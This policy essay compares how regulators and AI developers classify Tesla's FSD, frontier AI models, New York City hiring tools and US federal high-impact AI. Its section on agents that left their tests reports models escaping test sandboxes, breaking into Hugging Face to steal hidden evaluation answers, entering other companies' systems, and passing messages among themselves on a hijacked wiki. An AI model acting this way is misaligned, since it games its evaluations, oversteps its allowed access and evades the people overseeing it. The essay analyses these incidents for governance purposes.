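The drivers were also different. Under the 2018 rules, a test driver needed training, three years' driving experience and a nearly clean licence, with no drink-driving offence in the past ten years. Tesla planned to vet its next group of customers using insurance data and was preparing a video to explain the feature's limits.

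It is less clear how much safety information California lost. The California DMV has since abolished disengagement reports, explaining in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) that they included routine and precautionary interventions and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Crash reports combined with mileage would have been more useful because they would have shown officials whether the crash rate changed as Tesla released new versions.

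### A supervised product or a public test

Tesla's case for Level 2 is that the software could not handle many ordinary hazards, the driver had to watch the road at all times, and the company told customers so. The DMV's own demonstration supported this. A practical argument for the label is that drivers may be less attentive if they hear that a car is officially autonomous.

In *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2021) agrees that the software functioned as driver assistance, but he distinguishes this "functional" level from the "aspirational" level that the developer hopes to reach. Any self-driving prototype needs a human supervisor until it is safe. If supervision alone made a system Level 2, California's rules for testing with a driver would not apply to any system. Under later versions of J3016, it is "incorrect to classify"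 an automated feature as driver assistance simply because road tests require supervision. The version that California's regulations cited in 2021 did not contain that warning.

In 2016 Smith criticised Uber for testing self-driving cars in California without following the rules, but he did not put Tesla's Autopilot in the same class, because Uber called its cars self-driving and ran them to develop the technology, while Tesla's customers were mainly trying to get somewhere. By 2021 Tesla was using the term "full self-driving" and giving beta software to selected customers, who were told to be ready to act immediately. Musk had explained that internal testing could not cover every condition, "hence public beta". State law allows a manufacturer to designate non-employees as test drivers, so Smith concluded that these customers were doing a test driver's job. JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases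 Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021) raised the related safety concern that the customers had no training for that job.

The dispute is over what Tesla intended. The company wrote in its letters that the finished city-street feature would still be Level 2, but it sold the public a product whose name promised much more. Tesla could reconcile the two by treating City Streets as a finished assistance feature and any driverless software as a separate, later product. But it still plans to remove the human supervisor from FSD, and Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that it now aims to do so in customers' cars by the second quarter of 2027. This supports Smith's view of where the product was heading, although the software has had six years to change.

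Smith's test also has a weakness, because companies can easily disclaim their intentions, and a regulator that relied on intentions would encourage letters like Tesla's. A regulator that relied on ambitious product names instead might treat an ordinary lane-keeping system as a self-driving prototype. Smith is right that Tesla was testing an unfinished system on public roads, but the DMV had reasonable grounds in 2020 for thinking that its definition did not cover the system. That position became harder to defend once the system had hundreds of thousands of customers and the DMV itself had doubts.

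### The case over the names

The DMV acted more decisively on Tesla's advertising, opening its own review of the company's marketing in May 2021. The Center for Auto Safety (2018) had complained that the name "Autopilot" suggested an autonomous car, and said that state regulations barred manufacturers from describing a vehicle as autonomous unless it met the legal definition. A separate state law on such names took effect in January 2023 and, according to a commentary in CalMatters (2023), essentially banned Tesla from advertising its cars as Full Self-Driving.

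The DMV objected to the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a claim on Tesla's website that the system could make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The agency dates its accusations to November 2023, though Tesla was already contesting allegations in 2022. After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found the marketing misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days.

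On 16 December 2025, the DMV adopted the findings but softened the penalty (California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025)). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". By 17 February 2026 it had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and so avoided suspension, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

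Tesla also sued to overturn the ruling. In a complaint dated 13 February, its lawyers argued that the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser (Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*). Tesla has since renamed the product "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after German objections, but kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*).

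The ruling did nothing about permits or data. It helps Tesla's argument on classification. The DMV found the advertising false because the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles, either when the advertisements ran or in December 2025. The agency could still have required testing permits on the basis of Tesla's aims, but it would have had to explain why the same car was autonomous under the permit rules and not under the advertising rules.

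### California's rules in late 2026

The DMV adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026. The table gives the main requirements for ordinary passenger vehicles.

| Operation | DMV permit | Reports under these rules |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2, with the customer supervising | None | None |
| Testing at Level 3 or above with a test driver | Drivered testing permit | Crashes, mileage, system failures and hard braking |
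| Testing without a driver | Driverless testing permit, after 50,000 miles with a driver | As above, plus cases where a car gets stuck in traffic |
| Commercial driverless service | Deployment permit, after a further 50,000 driverless miles | Crashes, mileage, system failures and stuck cars |

Companies also need to prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026)). The DMV can now restrict a fleet's size, area, speed or operating hours, whereas before it could only suspend or revoke a permit. The new rules do not change the state Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxi companies (Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026)).

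California DMV's *Order to Adopt* removes the old exclusion for driver assistance from the definition of an autonomous vehicle, which now covers vehicles "capable or designed with the goal of" operating at Level 3 or above. To decide whether a vehicle qualifies, the DMV may use any relevant information, including demonstrations, other regulators' reports and the media. Gordon cited much the same kinds of evidence in 2022.

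This brings the rules closer to Smith's position, but the wording is still open to dispute. Just before the sentence about goals, the definition describes an autonomous vehicle as one that "is capable of" operating without a person's control or monitoring. Tesla could argue that its supervised cars don't meet that condition, whatever it hopes to build later. There is no public sign that the DMV has applied the new definition to these cars, and it should state whether it thinks the definition covers FSD (Supervised).

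Regulators are much less likely to overlook changes to a company's vehicles once the company is in the permit system. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains that applicants must give their software version so that officials can trace risks to particular releases. A company with a driverless testing permit must apply for a modification before it changes the automation level, operates on a new type of road or in a new area, or raises its maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour. Under a similar rule, Tesla would have needed approval to extend its system from highways to city streets, even though the declared automation level stayed the same.

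Requiring a full permit may be too strict for software that a driver supervises. California could instead require crash and mileage reports for any system that steers through city junctions, whatever its automation level. Tesla will still need permits to remove the driver in California, and the miles its customers have driven under the Level 2 label may not help it qualify. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a company must complete the first 50,000 miles on a drivered testing permit. By March 2021, Tesla's pilot had covered three times that distance across 37 states without such a permit.

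## When a new AI release counts as a new frontier model

Tesla largely decided for itself whether an update had moved its cars to a higher automation level. Leading AI developers make a similar judgement whenever they release a model. In less than three months, from November 2025 to February 2026, OpenAI released the programming models GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex. It judged the first to be below "High" capability in cybersecurity but treated the third as High, a level that requires stronger safeguards, even though the names suggest small updates.

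"Frontier model" usually means one of the most capable models of its time. Laws and companies define the term differently, and the definition can determine whether anyone outside the developer sees the results of safety tests.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The total includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so updates can turn an existing model into a frontier model.

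A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report includes the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to publish a safety framework that explains how it decides when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". One company could use a rise in test scores and another an increase in compute. Smaller frontier developers also have to report on substantially modified models, but they don't need a framework, so the public may never learn how they decide.

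A large developer is legally required to follow its framework, which would otherwise be a voluntary commitment. It can change the framework but must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

These reports are due only when a company makes a model available to others, and giving it to outside evaluators doesn't count. For models used internally, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

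### The EU Code of Practice

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider's new release often counts as the same model. The duty to reassess it comes mainly from the safety chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document from July 2025 that companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code.

Signatories must fully assess a model with systemic risk before they put it on the market. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that they must also assess risks "along the entire model lifecycle" and proceed with development or use only if they find the risks acceptable. During development, they run lighter evaluations at points they set, for example after a certain time or amount of training.

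After release, a signatory must update its Model Report, the safety file it gives the AI Office, if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The Code's examples include a material change in capabilities through further training, additional tools or more computation at run time, which covers gains from agentic scaffolding even when the model itself is unchanged. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

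A signatory must also update the report for its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant has changed. This fixed schedule is useful because it doesn't require anyone to decide first whether an update has produced a new model. The other update duties depend on the provider noticing that its own safety case has weakened.

### The companies' own rules

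OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all once tied new assessments to "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Later versions of their frameworks rely mainly on judgements about capability.

| Framework | Earlier trigger | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Effective compute doubles | A frontier model for outside release, an agent that substantially advances the frontier, a change in deployment that makes earlier reports inapplicable, or an update with unexpectedly large gains |
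| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | Effective compute rises fourfold, or six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements accumulate | A risk report every three to six months, plus further analysis if a new model is significantly more capable than those in the last report |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Effective compute rises sixfold, or three months of fine-tuning progress accumulate | A first outside release, or a later version with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance |

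The later triggers cover more of the ways models now improve. OpenAI's, for example, applies to significant agents that the company uses only internally. But an engineer could have calculated whether effective compute had doubled, whereas people can disagree about whether a model is "significantly more capable" or represents a "material increase". Anthropic's regular reports, like the EU's six-month schedule, avoid some of this difficulty.

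### GPT-4.1, a release without a system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 and promoted it as a clear improvement on GPT-4o, especially at programming. The company did not publish a system card, which describes a model's safety tests and risks. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate system card.

Critics argued that better performance made a safety report more important. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called system cards the industry's main tool for transparency but acknowledged that they were voluntary. No law then required them, since SB 53 had not passed and the EU's rules for general-purpose models did not apply until August.

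OpenAI explained its reasoning more fully in May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and did not surpass OpenAI's more capable o3 model in intelligence. The company also launched a web page with safety test results for its models, including GPT-4.1, but did not produce a system card.

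Heidecke's argument is reasonable if a system card is meant to warn of new dangers. If o3 had already passed tests for dangerous abilities, a weaker model would probably pass them too. But comparing models' intelligence can't rule out a change in behaviour such as emergent misalignment, so a company that skips the system card because a model isn't at the frontier may miss such a change.

OpenAI published its revised Preparedness Framework the day after the release. The framework covers "every frontier model" that the company plans to deploy externally, and gives o1 and o3 as examples, but it doesn't state how far behind the best model a release can be and still count as a frontier model.

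Under SB 53, Heidecke's comparison with o3 would not have exempted GPT-4.1, because the law defines a frontier model by its training compute. If training GPT-4.1 took more than 10^26 operations, OpenAI would have had to publish a transparency report, even though it already had a more capable model. At or below that threshold, the law would have required nothing for GPT-4.1, however capable it was. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether the law would have required a report.

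### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that it was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026). In the system card, OpenAI wrote more cautiously that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold but was treating it as High.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI's framework attaches several safeguards to High cybersecurity capability, including some against misalignment, in which the model might deceive its developers, hide its abilities or sabotage safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place before deployment.

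OpenAI replied that the framework requires them only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the system card.

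| Point | Midas Project and other critics | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the misalignment safeguards | High cybersecurity capability | High cybersecurity capability together with long-range autonomy |
| Whether the wording was clear | Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it didn't look ambiguous | Ambiguous, and clarified in the system card |
| Whether the model had long-range autonomy | OpenAI can't rule it out, since its previous, less advanced model already topped benchmarks for autonomous work | Not demonstrated in proxy tests or found by internal experts |

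OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense, because a model that can work alone for days has more opportunity for sabotage than one that a programmer checks every few minutes. But OpenAI wrote the framework, and it explained the extra condition only when it released a model that the condition affected. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets companies choose their own safety plan and change it when necessary. If OpenAI meant to require both capabilities, it should have amended the framework before the release.

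The company also handled uncertainty about the two capabilities differently. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, without definitive evidence. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy either, but there it treated the lack of proof as a reason not to apply the safeguards, which the same precaution would have required.

SB 53 does not clearly resolve the dispute. It excuses a false statement about compliance if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, which could protect what OpenAI wrote in the system card. The separate duty to comply with the framework has no such exception. A court would therefore have to decide what the framework meant, probably relying mainly on OpenAI's own account of what it intended.

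The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and there is no public sign that it has acted over the release. The same safeguard came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test. Fortune (2026) reported that experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its protections against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment.

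### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Next Web, two models, including OpenAI's flagship Sol, used an unknown flaw in third-party software to reach the internet. They then entered Hugging Face's production systems to steal the hidden answers to their own evaluation. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's later finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role".

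Anthropic announced on 30 July that Claude models had entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Its September report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* counted four incidents. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test, after guessing credentials that it treated as in scope (Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

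Rules that apply when a company releases a model are of little use here, since the harm can occur before release. The EU Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to reassess risks after a serious incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives the reporting deadlines as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Companies must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025)).

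These duties have not always produced timely reports. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May 2026, when its models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. In another case, OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, partly to pass messages to one another. OpenAI reported this incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, but the Commission would not say when. The incident doesn't clearly fit any of the Code's categories of harm, but it is the kind of event that should make a company test its models again.

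SB 53 covers even less. A loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to evade controls can also qualify, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. According to a California State Assembly analysis, changes to the bill narrowed some incident categories to those that cause harm. Johnston told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover events like those at OpenAI.

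### The Commission's enquiries

OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the Commission by 31 July (Foo, 2026), two days before its enforcement powers began. The AI Office later judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that the first such requests to leading providers covered outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

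According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, by November the Commission had asked the two companies for more information about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So far, neither company has been found to have broken the Act.

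### Does the research exemption cover escaped agents?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model or system on the market or puts it into service. In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews asked whether this exemption puts the incidents beyond the Commission's reach. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". In comments reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), he added that it would be a stretch to say an agent had been "put into service" because it had escaped.

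A Commission official said anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The breach of Hugging Face affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares a model's escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why a regulator would want to act, but Scannell's reading is closer to the text. The exemption depends on whether the company has placed the model on the market or put it into service, and damage to someone else doesn't change that. Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. However, the Act defines this as temporary testing, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check compliance, which suggests a deliberate trial rather than an escape.

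The Commission has a better argument for models that were already on sale. It told Soares that a provider's duties for advanced models run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU during the test, the test did not come before the model's release, and the exemption would not remove the company's duty to manage the model's risks.

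The internal research model is harder to bring under the Act. Pistillo, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the EU. Under the Act's preamble, a general-purpose model also counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into such a system. On this view, the Act could cover a model that OpenAI's staff used in their daily work, even if no customer had access, but a model they only tested would probably remain exempt.

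This argument has gaps. A preamble can guide the interpretation of a law but doesn't create duties by itself, and OpenAI could reply that its staff used the model only outside the EU. Pistillo also considers whether the Act applies when people in the EU use a system's output, but it isn't obvious that a company's servers "use" the output of an agent that breaks into them.

A company could instead rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads the exemption narrowly because the Act treats product-oriented research separately, and draws on EU chemicals law, which describes scientific research as taking place "under controlled conditions". A test that let an agent into another company's systems does not fit that description well. Pistillo wrote before the incidents and acknowledges that the analogy with chemicals law may not hold,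 partly because some scientific projects are far larger than a laboratory experiment.

Even if the Commission wins the argument, it may struggle to find a useful remedy. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the model and is using a different one. An order that names a single model would then have little effect. Pandit suggests clarifying which safeguards regulators could require, such as limits on internet access until the company has fixed the problem. That would address the company's testing practices, whichever model it tests next.

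### What a capability threshold settles

Capability thresholds prevent some disputes. OpenAI and its critics argued over whether GPT-4.1 was a "frontier" model, but nobody seriously disputed that OpenAI should treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI chose that classification itself, even though the model's name suggested a routine update. Neither the model's training compute nor its declared purpose as a programming tool would have distinguished it so clearly from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

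The disagreement over GPT-5.3-Codex was instead about which safeguards the classification required and whether a second capability had to be present. OpenAI could settle both questions in its own favour because it had written the framework, chosen the proxy tests and appointed the experts who interpreted them. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, makes a related complaint that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify evaluation results and compute figures.

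Outside verification would help with the test results but not with unclear wording. California could address the wording by requiring each developer to state in its framework which test and score determine whether a condition applies. If no adequate test exists, the developer should have to assume the condition is met. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to apply the misalignment safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex even on its own reading of the framework. Some developers would have to protect against abilities their models lack, but they would also have a good reason to build better tests.

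## Users who classify their own systems: New York hiring tools and US federal agencies

OpenAI classified models it had built, but under New York City's law on hiring tools and the US government's rules for its own AI, the organisation that uses a system decides whether the strict category applies. These users often know less about the software than its maker does, but more about how much their staff rely on it. Outsiders have checked some of the results in both cases.

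### New York's definition of a hiring tool

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* took effect in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, the city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

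The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. If it passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. In US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Illinois's amended human rights law, by contrast, has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

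New York's law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, interprets this phrase narrowly. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, a tool qualifies only if the employer does one of three things:

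- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgement.

Suppose two shops buy the same ranking tool. The first gives the tool's score 40% of the weight in hiring decisions, and an interview and a written test 30% each. The second gives the interview 40% and the score 30%. Only the first shop needs an audit under New York's rule. Many recruiters never set explicit weights, so an employer can often describe its process as either requiring an audit or not. The European Commission's draft test of appreciable influence is broader than New York's.

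### The search for posted audits

For *Null Compliance*, researchers trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. They chose 391 employers at random from a list of 511, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then verified the documents and asked the employers about anything the search had missed.

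They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices.

These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because nobody knows how many used a covered tool. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a missing document is a violation, a situation the researchers call "null compliance." They list seven possible explanations for a missing document, and the table adds what each would probably mean legally.

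| Explanation | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses one but doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still waiting for an auditor | Probably, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if it uses a covered tool |
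| It sends notices by email or post instead of publishing them | No, but this explains only a missing notice |
| It has posted the documents where they are hard to find | Possibly, since the audit summary must be conspicuous |

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may have had no automated hiring tool, while others may have had one they considered outside the law's definition. Nobody verified the answers, and 26 replies are too few to represent the whole sample.

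There is better evidence that some employers withhold audits. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. The auditors also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, had impact ratios below 0.8, yet only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published audits were that low. Employers have a reason to hide bad results, because a published audit could help someone sue them for discrimination. Such a case can cost far more than the city's fines, which *Null Compliance* puts at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year.

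Other employers have an innocent reason for not having an audit. One told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found that some employers had avoided the tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing the law. In those cases, the audit is missing because the law changed the employer's behaviour.

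The students searched in the law's first months, when auditors were still scarce, and their sample favoured professional jobs. But Gerchick et al. (2025) later looked for every public audit available by early November 2024 and found only 44 reports covering 116 audits, with audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. A shortage of auditors is therefore unlikely to be the main reason so few audits were found.

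### The state's audit of the city

DCWP waits for complaints before it investigates. This approach works poorly for this law because job applicants can't see how much weight an employer gives to a score. When *Null Compliance* was published, its researchers knew of no complaints.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". State auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached DCWP. The department had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. According to DLA Piper, DCWP had neither used its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office.

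The gap between 1 and 17 shows that DCWP missed apparent defects in the audits it read. Both reviews covered companies that had posted an audit, so they do not show how many employers had wrongly excluded themselves from the law.

The city accepted most of the recommendations, and DCWP agreed to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. Demonstrations could help most with classification, because an inspector could watch what a recruiter does with a score. But DCWP would have to visit employers that have posted nothing, and *Null Compliance* notes that the law gives the agency no power to investigate proactively.

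New York has a similar problem with its own software. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on its agencies to disclose the AI tools they use. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. If that study also counted the employers that use such tools, it would supply the missing total needed to calculate the rate of compliance with Local Law 144.

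### High-impact AI in the federal government

Federal agencies classify their AI under a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memorandum defines AI as "high-impact" if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights, safety or certain other interests.

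The memorandum lists 15 categories of use that OMB presumes to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, deciding who can receive benefits, assessing the risk posed by foreign visitors and screening applicants for federal jobs. Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and assess its impact. It must also monitor the system, train staff, provide human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate and collect feedback. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI.

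An agency can avoid some or all of these practices in three ways. Two of them need approval from its chief AI officer.

| Route | Who decides | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determination | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer in writing | The use does not meet the definition of high-impact | None of the practices apply |
| Waiver | The chief AI officer, who cannot delegate the decision | A practice would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations | The waived practices do not apply, and the officer must recertify the waiver every year |
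| Pilot | The chief AI officer | The programme is small and short, and people can opt out where possible | The practices apply only where practicable |

A determination removes the most safeguards but needs the least senior approval. The chief AI officer can overturn it at any time, and OMB can ask to see it. The memorandum also requires agencies to publish a summary of each determination and waiver with its justification. But the detailed publication instructions in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) cover waivers, and its inventory fields include none for the reasons behind a determination.

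Agencies may need few waivers if they can classify a use as ordinary instead. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) examined four agencies' compliance plans. Two did not anticipate any waivers, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the General Services Administration had not disclosed whether they had any.

The presumption is also weaker than it looks because it covers the listed uses only where AI "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, which is also the main test in the definition. An agency that thinks its tool is not a principal basis can therefore either rebut the presumption or claim that it never applied. If the agency claims it never applied, it has no determination to report.

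### What the federal inventories contain

Federal agencies other than the Defense Department and the intelligence services must publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 3,611 uses at 41 agencies in OMB's combined file for 2025. Agencies classified 445 of these as high-impact and determined that another 110, though presumed high-impact, were not. DHS had 49 uses in the second group, according to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*.

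The share of high-impact uses varies greatly between agencies.

| Agency | Reported uses | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |

NASA told the government technology news site FedScoop that most of its uses were still in research (*FedScoop's Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has not explained its low number. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 89 health and medical uses at HHS and 166 at Veterans Affairs, so differences in their work are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

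Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that had carried the Biden administration's equivalent labels, 175 remained in the strict category and 32 left it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Another eight entered it. This suggests that agencies did not remove the label wholesale when the rules changed. But Brookings matched uses by agency and name, so it would have missed any that an agency renamed. For more than half of the downgrades, agencies argued that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision.

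That phrase is open to interpretation. When the earlier rules used the same words, Just Security argued that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor in a decision. Brookings quotes the current test as "the principal basis", which would be much narrower. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision-making process.

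### Addresses for immigration officers

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, uses a tool called ELITE, supplied by the software company Palantir. A language model extracts addresses from documents such as criminal records and warrants, and officers use the results as leads. ELITE falls under a category presumed to be high-impact, but DHS determined that ELITE was not.

In its inventory entry for *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, the Department of Homeland Security gives two main reasons for not classifying the system as high-impact. Its output is limited to address data, and officers review that output before acting as part of a wider investigation. The second reason is not enough by itself, because OMB's memorandum allows a high-impact finding whether or not a person oversees the decision.

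The first reason depends on whether officers check each address against the original warrant. If they do, the model mostly saves them reading time, but if they don't, its output largely determines which address they visit. The entry does not include how often officers check or correct the addresses, so the public cannot tell whether the classification is right.

### Reports about children's safety

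The second example comes from the Office of Refugee Resettlement, a part of HHS that receives hundreds of "notice of concern" forms a day about children released from its care. In 2024, the office listed an AI tool that would extract information from the forms and recommend which ones staff should handle first. HHS placed that use in the strict category.

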